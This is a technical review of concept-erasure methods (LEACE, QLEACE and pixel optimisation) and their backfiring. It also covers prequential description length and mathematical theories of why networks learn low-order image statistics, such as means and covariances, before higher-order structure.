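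The classes now have the same mean and variance, so no quadratic classifier can beat a constant classifier. But any value below 0.11 or above 0.89 must come from class A, and 42% of A's values lie there. Before the edit, both classes had the same range, so this rule would have been useless.

The classes above already differed in shape, since B took only the two extreme values, but shifting the means alone can also create information that was not there before. Suppose that two classes of images both use all 256 brightness levels, and that their means at some pixel are 0.40 and 0.47. Equalising the means adds 0.035 to one class and subtracts it from the other. Since 0.035 corresponds to 8.925 brightness levels, every value of one class now lies 0.925 of the way between two original levels, and every value of the other lies 0.075 of the way. Before the edit, almost any value could have come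 from either class. After it, a single pixel identifies the class with certainty, even though the means are equal.

EleutherAI, the research organisation where Quirke and Belrose worked, had warned about this problem with a label-dependent version of LEACE. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data, which EleutherAI calls backfiring. Ordinary LEACE edits each image without using its label, so by the data processing inequality, the edited image can't contain more information about the label than the original did.

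In photographs, a single pixel may carry much less information about the class than in these examples, but a network can combine thousands of pixels. A dataset can therefore lose all the class information in its means and covariances and still end up with more class information in total than it had before.

### Two ways to avoid the leak

Quirke and Belrose tried two other kinds of quadratic erasure. The first, approximate label-free QLEACE (ALF-QLEACE), applies the same transformation to every image. It begins with LEACE, then finds the direction along which any class's covariance differs most from the average covariance of all classes. It removes all variation along that direction from every image and repeats the search on what is left.

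This method can't leak the label, but it leaves some of the covariance differences in place. In the one-pixel example, any affine map that treats both classes alike multiplies both standard deviations by the same factor, so B's stays 1.73 times as large as A's unless the factor is zero. Such a map can therefore equalise the pixel's variance across the classes only by deleting the pixel. With many pixels, deleting every direction along which some classes differ could remove most of the image, and Quirke and Belrose deleted only a few. In the CIFARNet ship they show, ALF-QLEACE removed 15 of 12,288 directions and still made the picture harder to make out, presumably because these directions held broad patterns of light and dark.

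The other alternative is to optimise the dataset's pixels directly. The objective penalises differences between the class means and the overall mean, differences between the class covariances and the overall covariance, and distance from the original images. Quirke and Belrose tuned the weights on these penalties until almost no quadratic information about the class was left.

The values stay in the permitted range, but the direction in which a pixel moves still depends on the image's class, so the data processing inequality doesn't rule out backfiring for this method either. The claim that it doesn't backfire is based on the experiments.

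### Measuring how hard a dataset is to learn

Final accuracy is a poor measure of how hard a dataset was to learn, because two networks can end at the same accuracy after very different amounts of data. Quirke and Belrose instead used prequential description length, which Voita and Titov had adapted to compare the internal representations of language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

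The idea comes from data compression. Alice has a set of images with labels, and Bob has only the images. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any compression, which costs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per label for ten classes. Both then train the same network, from the same random starting point, on the labels that Bob now has. Alice uses the network's predictions to compress the next block, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label to which the network gave probability p. They retrain on the larger set and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the prequential description length:

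L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1, given the images).

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the network trained on all labels up to block i. Alice doesn't have to send the network, since Bob can reproduce it.

Suppose there are 1,000 images in ten classes, and the blocks end at images 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. The labels in the first block are uncompressed and take 332 bits. If one network needs 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 bits per label for the three compressed blocks, its description length is 332 + 250 + 600 + 750 = 1,932 bits. If another needs 3.2, 3.0 and 1.5 bits, its description length is 2,302 bits. Both finish at the same quality, but the second network's description length is 370 bits longer because it learned more slowly from the early images.

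Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy and description length give opposite rankings. They trained classifiers to predict words' parts of speech from the lowest layer of a language model, and to predict tags they had assigned to words at random. Accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173, because the classifier had to memorise the random tags word by word.

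Blier and Ollivier used deep networks to compress the labels of MNIST, an easy dataset, to 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of their uncompressed size (*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, 2018).

Quirke and Belrose calculate a version of the same quantity, the area under the learning curve. They train networks on datasets of increasing size and plot validation loss against the number of training images. A larger area means that a network needed more images to reach the same loss. The distributional simplicity bias concerns training steps rather than the number of images, so they also plot the loss over the course of training on the full dataset.

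The difference between the prequential description length and the code length under the final network measures what it cost to learn the network in the first place. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this gap the regret. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use prequential coding to estimate the cost of a predictor, and they propose that networks behave as if they were minimising a total of

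cost of the predictor + N × extra bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples. If a predictor based on a simple feature costs 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, and one based on a complex feature costs 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1, the simple one gives the shorter total up to N = 1,900 / 0.4 = 4,750. In tests with coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features as the theory predicted. On this account, erasing low-order statistics should raise the description length because it removes the cheap predictors that would have served well on small datasets.

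### Slower learning without class means

Quirke and Belrose trained two kinds of simpler network on CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, feedforward networks in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer) and LeNets with a matching number of parameters. They trained ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 only on CIFAR-10. All results are averages over five random seeds. They randomly flipped and cropped the training images, which can't restore the erased differences because flipping and cropping are linear and ignore the label.

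LEACE raised both the description length and the final loss in all of these settings. The effect was about the same size across architectures and varied little with network width and depth. Widening the networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't lower the description length. Quirke and Belrose scaled the learning rates to make networks of different widths comparable, and they suggest that LEACE would slow learning even in infinitely wide networks.

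Needing more examples after erasure is consistent with the distributional simplicity bias, but any learner that uses all the available information should need more examples once some of it is gone. The bias specifically predicts that the delay should come early in training, when networks would otherwise be using means and covariances. The loss curves for QLEACE provide better evidence on this point. QLEACE, which erases differences in covariance as well as in means, slowed ConvNeXt and Swin in the early epochs (passes through the training set) more than LEACE or any other kind of erasure did.

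The early delay could also arise because QLEACE makes the images less intelligible. One could test this by applying one of the ten QLEACE maps, chosen at random, to each image, which would distort the images about as much without equalising the classes. If the networks then learned nearly as slowly, the missing statistics could explain only a small part of the delay.

### Backfiring

In MLPs, QLEACE generally increased the description length and the final loss more than LEACE did, as expected, since it erases more. With the ReLU activation function, the increases were larger in deeper MLPs, while with GELU and SwiGLU they were larger in shallow ones.

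ConvNeXt and Swin behaved differently. After about 16 epochs, their loss on the QLEACE images dropped sharply, and they finished with a lower loss than networks trained on the unedited photographs. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to class information that the label-dependent maps had added to higher-order statistics. For the networks to use this information at validation, the validation images must also have been edited using their labels. The lower loss therefore doesn't mean that the networks had become better at recognising objects, and they would have no reason to do better on ordinary photographs, which lack the added information.

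The drop came too late to bring Swin's description length below its value on the unedited data, and it ended up close to the value for LEACE. ConvNeXt's description length did fall below its value on the unedited data. The erasure also backfired for simple networks, namely MLPs with two or three layers trained on CIFARNet.

The table gives the description lengths for a version of CIFAR-10 in which Quirke and Belrose rescaled every pixel to mean zero and variance one before erasure.

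| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Pixel optimisation | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 ± 0.05 | 8.49 ± 0.10 | 8.94 ± 0.14 | 10.02 ± 0.08 | 11.41 ± 0.00 |
| LeNet | 5.62 ± 0.02 | 6.59 ± 0.28 | 6.83 ± 0.11 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 8.68 ± 0.24 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 ± 0.09 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 4.92 ± 0.05 | 5.37 ± 0.02 | 1.67 ± 0.20 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 ± 0.03 | 9.00 ± 0.13 | 8.67 ± 1.20 | 9.29 ± 0.06 | 9.08 ± 0.13 |

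These numbers must be total description lengths, not increases as Quirke and Belrose's caption describes them, because the column for unedited data would otherwise contain zeros. The table has no units, and the larger values can't be averages per label, since guessing takes only 3.32 bits per label. Comparing numbers within a row is safest.

For the MLP, LEACE raised the description length by 19% and QLEACE by 60%. The zero spread for QLEACE may mean that these MLPs never did better than guessing, which would give almost the same loss in every run. For ConvNeXt, QLEACE cut the description length by two thirds.

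The table is less favourable to LEACE than the summary of the results. LEACE raised ConvNeXt's description length by only 2%, which is less than the reported spread, so it is unclear whether erasing the differences between class means hinders ConvNeXt at all on rescaled images.

### Easier data with less information

Pixel optimisation increased the description length in every architecture and did not backfire. It affected MLPs much less than QLEACE did, so Quirke and Belrose suspected that some quadratic information had survived the editing.

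Surprisingly, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE did on images that had not been rescaled, although it starts with LEACE and only removes more. The additional step made these images easier to learn from even though, by the data processing inequality, it can't have added information about the class.

Quirke and Belrose suggest that deleting the directions with the most variation works like a partial normalisation of the data, which often helps networks train. The effect of rescaling supports this idea. LEACE is optimal for every way of weighting the pixels, so rescaling them before LEACE gives the same images as rescaling them afterwards. The rescaled and unrescaled LEACE images contain the same information, yet MLPs had a clearly lower description length on the rescaled ones. If convenient scaling explains the advantage of ALF-QLEACE, the advantage should disappear on rescaled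 images. It disappeared for the MLP and LeNet but remained for ConvNeXt, and the spread for Swin is too large to tell. Quirke and Belrose call the outcome ambiguous.

Description length therefore depends on how much class information the images contain and how easily a particular network and optimiser can extract it. This limits what one can conclude from small differences, such as LEACE's 2% for ConvNeXt. It matters less for large effects, such as QLEACE's on the MLP, although image distortion may account for part of that difference.

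Quirke and Belrose conclude that LEACE is a reliable way to make features harder to learn, and advise caution with all the quadratic methods.

### Erasure beyond the covariance

Most later research on erasure concerns embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent text, rather than images. A typical task is to remove a person's gender from the embedding of a short biography while keeping their profession. The goal is to prevent even a nonlinear classifier from recovering the erased attribute, which requires more than making the classes' means and covariances equal.

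LEACE makes class means equal, which is equivalent to giving every coordinate of the embedding zero covariance with the label. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) extend this condition to a rich family of nonlinear functions of the embedding, which guarantees that the embedding is fully independent of the label. They train a sequence of networks that reduce these covariances step by step, and track how much useful information each step removes.

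Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to turn an embedding into a code and another to rebuild the embedding from the code and the attribute being erased. A penalty discourages dependence between the code and the attribute. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code retains everything else in the embedding. The proof assumes that this remaining content is independent of the attribute to begin with, and it doesn't guarantee that training meets the two conditions.

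*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) starts with LEACE and then deletes two directions along which the class covariances differ strongly, much as ALF-QLEACE does. It then repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier and nudges the embeddings to make the classifier's predictions worse, keeping them close to the region that natural embeddings occupy.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes the method closest to QLEACE. It gives each class its own invertible map to a common distribution, whereas QLEACE matches only the mean and covariance. Each map alternates between rotating the data and applying a quantile map to every coordinate. A classifier predicts each embedding's class to choose its map, so the procedure depends only on the embedding and can't add information about the true class. Wrong predictions send some embeddings through the wrong map, which limits how complete the erasure can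 be. In training experiments like those of Quirke and Belrose, the maps could also leave traces of the classifier's prediction that are easier for a network to use than the original features.

The most complete erasure would transport each class to the Wasserstein barycentre of the full distributions. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) shows that this is the optimal solution for a class of objectives if the result must be independent of the erased attribute. This erasure would not suit a study of learning order, because the images would contain no class information for a network to learn. Such a study needs an edit that equalises the means and covariances, keeps the existing higher-order differences and adds no new ones, and none of these methods is designed to do that.

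## Mathematical accounts of the order in which statistics are learned

Experiments with grafted images, clones and erased datasets suggest that networks use means and covariances before finer structure. Three mathematical arguments explain why. Belrose and colleagues expand the loss in the moments of the data, Refinetti and colleagues follow the weights of a single neuron through training, and research on the "information exponent" gives the number of samples SGD needs to find a pattern that appears only in statistics of a given order.

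### The loss as a sum over moments

Let L(x) be the loss of a network with fixed weights on an image x from some class, and let μ be the class mean. For an image with a single pixel, the Taylor series around the mean is

L(x) = L(μ) + L′(μ)(x − μ) + L″(μ)(x − μ)²/2 + L‴(μ)(x − μ)³/6 + …

Averaging over the class removes the second term, because x − μ averages to zero:

E L(x) = L(μ) + L″(μ) E(x − μ)²/2 + L‴(μ) E(x − μ)³/6 + …

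The averages on the right are central moments, which are moments of the distance from the mean. The first of them is the variance. For many pixels, Belrose and colleagues write the series as

E L(x) = Σ_α (∂^α L)(μ) / α! · E[(x − μ)^α],

where α lists how often each pixel occurs in a product. For two pixels and α = (1, 2), the moment is E[(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)²], α! is 1! × 2! = 2, and ∂^α L is the derivative taken once in x₁ and twice in x₂. If the terms up to order k give nearly the whole sum, the loss responds only to statistics up to order k.

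Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why the early terms should dominate at first. Pixel values are at most 1, so products of more of them are smaller, and the factorials shrink the later terms further. During training, the derivatives of the loss become correlated with the matching moments, which can inflate the higher terms. Belrose and colleagues find it natural to suppose that this happens to the second order first, then the third, and so on. They add that gradient descent would probably work first on the terms that make up most of the loss.

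The logistic loss for two classes shows the idea in numbers. It is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's score in favour of the correct class, and around z = 0 it equals

0.693 − z/2 + z²/8 − z⁴/192 + …

If the scores of a barely trained network follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, the second-order term contributes 0.031 to the average loss and the fourth-order term only −0.001. If training raises the standard deviation to 3, the contributions become 1.13 and −1.27, and the lower-order terms no longer dominate. When z is a weighted sum of pixels, its moments are combinations of pixel moments of the same order, so larger weights make the loss depend more on higher-order pixel statistics.

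The argument has several weak points:

- **Convergence.** The series for the logistic loss converges only when z is between −π and π. A score of π corresponds to a probability of 96% on the correct class. For a network that is often more confident than this, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse.
- **The number of moments.** Belrose and colleagues expect the shrinking size of the moments to roughly offset their growing number when pixels are independent. But a CIFAR-10 image has about 1,000 times as many distinct third-order moments as second-order ones. If pixels typically lie 0.25 from their means, one more factor makes a product about four times smaller, not 1,000 times. The factorial doesn't help much either, because α! is 1 for any product of different pixels.
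- **Central moments.** The inequality that Belrose and colleagues use, E(xᵢxⱼ) ≤ E(xᵢ), concerns ordinary moments, while the formula contains central ones. Central moments need not shrink with order. The earlier example of three black or white pixels had covariances of zero and a third central moment of −1/8.
- **Kinks.** Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It has a kink at zero, so it has no Taylor series there. Belrose and colleagues reply that smooth functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. However, closer approximations have larger derivatives. The function ln(1 + e^(100z))/100 never differs from ReLU by more than 0.007, but its second derivative reaches 25 and its third about 960.

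The higher terms can therefore be small only if the derivatives are small or cancel one another. Belrose and colleagues assume this when they call the derivatives "reasonably well-behaved at initialization", which is plausible for a network with small random weights. In the logistic example, all the moments of order n combine into a single number, the nth moment of z divided by a factorial, however many pixels there are. But low orders then dominate early because of the starting weights as much as the data. Belrose and colleagues offer the expansion as an intuition, not a proof that networks learn the orders in sequence.

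### One neuron and two rectangles

Refinetti and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to derive the order of learning from the equations of training. Their dataset has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The first two numbers of each input, x₁ and x₂, are the coordinates of a random point in its class's rectangle, and the rest are standard Gaussian noise. A line parallel to the x₁ axis separates the two rectangles perfectly.

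The following rectangles have this property, though the numbers are not from the paper. Class +1 fills the rectangle with x₁ from −1 to 3 and x₂ from 0.1 to 2.1. Class −1 is its mirror image through the origin, with x₁ from −3 to 1 and x₂ from −2.1 to −0.1. The sign of x₂ gives the class, but x₁ is also informative because it tends to be larger in class +1.

The neuron passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped function. Its answer changes where the sum crosses a fixed value, which happens along a straight line in the plane of x₁ and x₂. Training changes only the weights, so it can turn or shift this line but not bend it. The neuron therefore computes the same simple kind of function throughout training, and only the statistics that determine the line's direction change. It thus shows the distributional simplicity bias without learning increasingly complex functions.

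Refinetti and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised form of SGD with infinitely small steps and a gradient averaged over all the data. They expanded the S-shaped activation function in powers of the weighted sum of the inputs. Each additional power adds one more factor of the input to the averages, which brings in the next-order moment.

When no powers of the weighted sum are included, the weights move in the direction of E(yx), which is half the difference m between the class means. In the example, this direction is (1, 1.1), and a line perpendicular to it misclassifies 4.5% of the points.

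**Covariances.** With the first power, the second moments of the inputs enter, and the weights w settle where

M w ∝ m, with M = W + m mᵀ/4.

M is the second-moment matrix of both classes together, and W is the average covariance matrix within a class. Since m mᵀ w is a multiple of m, moving it to the right-hand side gives w ∝ W⁻¹m. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating two classes. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the discriminant divides each mean difference by the variance of that input. The variances in the example are 4/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, so the direction becomes (0.23, 1) and the error falls to 0.45%.

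**The fourth cumulant.** The second power adds nothing new, because the rectangles are symmetric. The third power brings in the fourth moments. Refinetti and colleagues split these into a part that a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would also have and a remainder, the fourth cumulant κ₄. Assuming that the remainder is small, they found a correction to the discriminant in the direction

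−W⁻¹ κ₄(w, w, w).

A uniform distribution with half-width a has variance a²/3 and fourth cumulant −2a⁴/15. The correction for each coordinate is thus proportional to a²w³. In the example, the correction points along (0.047, 1), which is much closer to the perfect direction (0, 1) than the discriminant is, and a line perpendicular to the correction would make no errors. The correction is only added to the discriminant, so the weights turn part of the way toward the correction's direction.

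In simulations with ordinary SGD, the weights first aligned with the difference between the means, then turned towards Fisher's discriminant, and finally moved towards the perfect classifier. Refinetti and colleagues also repeated the calculation with the full fourth moment instead of the cumulant. The resulting correction pointed in roughly the wrong direction, so the part of the fourth moment that a Gaussian would share does not help the neuron.

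In the second stage, the covariances only determine how much weight the neuron gives each mean difference. They don't distinguish the classes, because both rectangles have the same covariance matrix. This is a weaker use of covariances than "learning second-order statistics" suggests. If the class means were equal, m would be zero and the formulas for all three stages would give zero weights, so a network that recognises ships by their covariances alone must learn by some other mechanism. The model also has no third-order stage, because the rectangles are symmetric.

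The correction assumes the classes are only slightly non-Gaussian, but a uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and no distribution can go below −2. Refinetti and colleagues state that the analysis can't readily be extended even to two-layer networks. Expanding a deep network around its initial weights would give a similar sequence of orders, but that expansion becomes inaccurate early in training for networks that learn their own features.

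### How many samples a hidden direction takes

The single-neuron analysis explains the order of the stages but not how long each one lasts. In 2021, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the information exponent, a number that explains the duration for one kind of problem.

Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, define it for inputs made of d independent standard Gaussian values, with a label y = g(z) that depends only on z, the component of the input along one hidden direction. The definition uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin with

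h₁ = z, h₂ = z² − 1, h₃ = z³ − 3z, h₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of g(z)hₖ(z) is nonzero. It is 2 for g = z² and 3 for g = z³ − 3z. For g = z³ it is only 1, because the average of z³ × z is 3, so a linear method can detect the direction.

The exponent can be defined similarly when the structure is in the inputs themselves. Suppose the component along a hidden direction v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The averages of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are zero, as they would be for Gaussian noise, but the average of h₄ is 1 − 6 + 3 = −2, which is the fourth cumulant. The exponent is therefore 4, and the direction cannot be found from the mean, covariance or third moments.

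The exponent determines the number of samples through a race between signal and noise. Let α be the overlap between the neuron's weights, scaled to length one, and the hidden direction. A random start gives α ≈ 1/√d. On average, a step of size η increases α by an amount proportional to ηα^(k−1). Each step also adds a random error of about η, because it uses only one image. Over n steps the errors add up to about η√n, which must stay below the initial overlap 1/√d, so η can be at most about 1/√(nd). Doubling α takes about α/(ηα^(k−1)) = d^((k−2)/2)/η steps. Putting in the largest allowed η and solving for n gives

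n ≈ d^(k−1).

For k ≥ 3, growth accelerates after the first doubling, so the search near the starting point takes most of the time. For k = 2, each doubling takes about d samples, and several doublings add a logarithmic factor. For k = 1, the total is about d samples. The table gives the values for d = 1,024, the number of pixels in a 32 × 32 greyscale image, without constants or logarithms.

| Order k at which the direction first shows | Initial push, α^(k−1) | Samples needed | For d = 1,024 |
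|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | d | 1,024 |
| 2 | 0.03 | d | 1,024 |
| 3 | 0.001 | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | 0.00003 | d³ | 1.1 billion |

### The order of learning in denoising networks

Bardone and colleagues applied this theory to diffusion models. To check first whether such a network learns statistics in this order, they trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it, to denoise greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Throughout training, they tested it on real images and on two Gaussian clones, one matching the real images' pixel means and the other matching both their means and covariances.

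At first, the loss was the same on all three test sets. The loss on the clone with only the correct means then stopped improving, while the losses on the real images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance kept falling together. After about step 1,000, the network denoised the real images better than the Gaussian samples. The curves are averages over three random initialisations. The order was the same on 100,000 celebrity faces, shrunk to 80 × 80 greyscale pixels, though the curves were noisier.

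Equal loss is easier to interpret here than equal accuracy is for a classifier. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise. If the network is an affine function of its input, this average involves products of at most two pixel values, so it is the same for any two datasets with equal means and covariances. A difference in loss therefore shows that the network has become nonlinear in a way that suits real images. The statistics in this experiment describe all the images together, whereas the classifier experiments concern differences between classes.

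For the theory, Bardone and colleagues used synthetic inputs of the form

x = √βᵤ λ u + √βᵥ ν v + noise.

Here λ is a standard Gaussian variable and ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs have extra variance along u, which appears in the covariance matrix. Along v, the noise is reduced so that the total variance is exactly 1, and when λ and ν are independent, v shows up only in the fourth cumulant. The denoiser is a single neuron whose input also passes directly to the output. It was trained on a fresh sample at every step, with its weights rescaled to length one each time.

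Their version of the exponent, the diffusion information exponent, is the smallest k for which two numbers are both non-zero: the kth Hermite coefficient of the data and the (k − 1)th coefficient of a function built from the neuron's nonlinearity and the loss. The network must therefore be able to exploit the structure as well as the data containing it. They prove that

- the neuron finds u after slightly more than linearly many samples in d;
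- if λ and ν are independent, it can't find v with fewer than about d³ samples;
- if λ and ν are positively correlated, it also finds v after slightly more than linearly many samples, provided that the initial weights overlap with u and v with the same sign.

The first two results together prove the distributional simplicity bias for this model, and the gap between the stages widens as the inputs grow.

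However, the proof doesn't explain the timing in the U-Net experiment. The U-Net began to use higher-order structure after processing about 100,000 images (100 per step), about 10,000 times fewer than d³. Bardone and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They expect that smoothing techniques could reduce the requirement for SGD from d³ to d², but that is still about a million images.

The third result suggests how the neuron could avoid this difficulty in photographs, whose structures of different orders are probably not independent. By the formula for x, the covariance between the components along u and v is √(βᵤβᵥ) E(λν), which is zero only if λ and ν are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, the covariance matrix already gives partial information about the direction v. The neuron finds this direction through second-order statistics and can then use the fourth-order structure along it,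 so its higher-order learning depends partly on the covariance. Ricci and colleagues found a related speed-up in learning from the phases of images with a realistic spectrum.

This fits Batterman and Woodward's argument that an explanation of deep learning must include the structure of the data as well as the learner. They note that images have particular regularities, such as smooth regions with abrupt edges and statistics that are similar at every scale. The d³ theorem gives their argument some support, since networks could hardly learn higher-order structure from so few photographs if it were as isolated as v is when λ and ν are independent.

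### Assumptions that real training breaks

The theorems assume that the neuron sees each input once, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained for 168 passes through CIFAR-10. Tsiolis and colleagues show that reusing samples can greatly reduce the number needed. If y = z³ − 3z, the exponent is 3 and ordinary online SGD needs about d² samples. But the average of y²h₂(z) is not zero, so y² has exponent 2. Taking two steps on the same sample puts y² into the update, which reduces the number of samples needed to about d. This works only if the first step is large enough. With a small learning rate, SGD again needs about d² samples.

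Reuse helps by transforming the label, so the label must take more than two values. If y can only be +1 or −1, every function of y has the form a + by, and the exponent stays the same. Reuse therefore doesn't help in this way on a two-class problem, and it isn't clear how much it helps with the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

**Weights of fixed length.** Standard training doesn't rescale the weights to length one after every step. This may not matter much in supervised problems, since *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of about d^(k−1) for standard SGD too. But in the denoising problem, Bardone and colleagues prove that without rescaling, the weights can shrink to zero and never recover v, even when the neuron's nonlinearity is the best possible one for the data.

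In simulations with 100 inputs, a network with one hidden unit stayed near zero, but a network with 100 hidden units found v, with either SGD or the Adam optimiser. Width can therefore remove an obstacle that the single-neuron theory predicts. There is no comparable theorem for a U-Net or a ConvNeXt. Bardone and colleagues trained the U-Net with Adam, and they don't expect its time scales to match those of the theory.

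The results hold in the limit of large d, for data with one or two special directions in Gaussian noise. Photographs have many special directions of very different strengths. At any fixed image size, a strong fourth-order feature could in principle be learned before a weak covariance feature, because the theorems describe how the number of samples grows with d but don't specify the constants.

### Frequency as a rival explanation

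Networks might learn low-order statistics first for a reason other than their low order. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, so some explanations that seem to compete may describe different things.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks simply favour frequent patterns. This explanation competes with the distributional bias, but the two are hard to tell apart using text. In text, word frequencies take the place of moments, and a pair of words can never occur more often than either of its words. Both explanations therefore predict that a language model learns single words before pairs.

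There is good evidence that how often something appears in the training data affects when a network learns it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes language models that acquire facts only after a long plateau, which depends on how often different entities occur in the data. It also reports that transformers learned to pick up new tasks from examples in their input only if the training data had bursts of repeated items and a long tail of rare classes. But these results don't compare a low-order pattern with a higher-order one that is equally common.

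In the model of Bardone and colleagues, every input contains components along both u and v, so the two patterns are equally frequent. When λ and ν are independent, the neuron still learns u after about d samples and v only after about d³, so frequency can't explain the gap. But frequency could explain much of the order in which networks learn the statistics of photographs, where no one has measured the combined effect of frequency and statistical order.

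### Short descriptions as a rival explanation

The second rival is the theory of Marty and colleagues that networks favour predictors with short descriptions until the dataset is large enough for a predictor with a longer description to save bits overall. They tested it by training networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The colour often agreed with the label, but the link between them differed between several groups of images, and a small watermark in the rightmost column of pixels showed which group an image came from. Enlarging the set of possible watermarks made the watermark cue harder to describe without changing the digits. As the theory predicts, more data moved the networks from relying on colour to relying on shape in one setting, and from shape to the watermark cue in another.

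Description length gives the right order for generic statistics. A classifier that uses pixel means needs about 3,000 weights per class for CIFAR-10, one that uses covariances needs millions, and one that uses third-order moments needs billions. But description length gives the wrong answer for a single hidden direction. Both u and v consist of d numbers, so they take about the same number of bits to describe. Suppose each number takes 10 bits and d = 1,024, so that describing v takes 10,240 bits. If knowing v saves 0.1 bits per label in telling structured images from noise, the total savings exceed the length of the description after about 100,000 images. For images with twice as many pixels, description length predicts that about twice as many images are needed, while the information exponent predicts that SGD needs about eight times as many.

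Marty and colleagues could reply that they estimate description length with prequential coding, not by counting numbers, so a direction that is hard for SGD to find has a long description. This makes the prediction agree with the theorem again, but only because the description length now includes the difficulty that the theory was meant to explain. The theory also needs a further assumption to predict the order of learning within one training run, because it predicts which predictor a network settles on for a given dataset size.

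*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) gives some support to the explanation based on short descriptions. Its networks tended to rely on a few broad, slowly varying patterns in the images, although many fine patterns would have predicted the label better. SGD could equally explain this, since broad patterns account for most of the variance in photographs and so influence early training most. The paper also cites evidence that optimisers that don't use gradients favour simple solutions too, perhaps because these occupy a much larger share of the space of possible weights. If so, part of the preference for simple solutions doesn't come from gradient descent. But this argument concerns the solution that training reaches, and that share alone doesn't determine which statistics a network uses earlier in training.

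## Exchanging the Fourier amplitudes and phases of images

In textures, whose statistics are nearly the same at every position, Fourier amplitudes determine the covariances and phases carry only higher-order structure. Experimenters can exchange either one between images to see which one a network's output follows.

### Amplitude and phase

For a row of d pixels with values x(0), …, x(d − 1), the Fourier coefficient at frequency k is

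X(k) = Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πikn/d) = ρ(k) e^(iφ(k)).

Here ρ(k) is the amplitude, or strength, of the wave that completes k cycles along the row, and φ(k) is its phase, or position. In a two-dimensional image, each wave has one frequency across and one down, so a 32 × 32 greyscale image has 1,024 coefficients. The coefficient at frequency zero is the sum of all pixel values, which measures overall brightness.

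In a row of four pixels with one white (1) and three black (0), the Fourier coefficients are 1, 1, 1 and 1 if the first pixel is white, and 1, −i, −1 and i if the second is white. Every amplitude is 1 in both cases, so moving the white pixel changes only the phases. Where an edge appears also depends on the phases, because edges form where many waves rise or fall together.

In 1981, Oppenheim and Lim combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, as Yıldırım (2026) recounts in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*. The result looked like the image that had supplied the phases.

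### Why amplitudes fix the covariances

Suppose that a class has mean zero and that the covariance of two pixels depends only on their displacement τ. We write it as c(τ). The covariance between the coefficients at frequencies k and l is the average of X(k) times the complex conjugate of X(l), which works out as

E[X(k) X(l)*] = Σ_τ c(τ) e^(−2πikτ/d) · Σₘ e^(−2πi(k−l)m/d).

When k ≠ l, the second sum adds d points spaced evenly around a circle, so it is zero and the two frequencies are uncorrelated. When k = l, the coefficient is multiplied by its own conjugate, so the phase cancels and the left side becomes E[ρ(k)²]. These average squared amplitudes form the power spectrum, which contains the same information as the covariances.

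The derivation treats the row as a ring, with the last pixel next to the first. Real patches don't wrap around, so the split is only approximate for them. Ricci and colleagues cite results showing that the approximation is good for large inputs.

They also prove that if such a class is Gaussian, its phases are independent and uniformly distributed. Any pattern in the phases is therefore a sign of higher-order structure. Amplitudes can carry higher-order structure too. Suppose the amplitude at some frequency is always 1 in one class, and is 0 or √2 with equal probability in another. The average square is 1 in both classes, but the average fourth power is 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

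### Gaussian transport as a filter

As mentioned earlier, Gaussian transport becomes a convolution if both classes have position-independent covariances. Let p(k) and q(k) be their power spectra. In Fourier space, the matrices in the general formula are all diagonal, so it reduces to ordinary arithmetic at each frequency:

A(k) = p^(−½) (p^½ q p^½)^½ p^(−½) = √(q(k) / p(k)).

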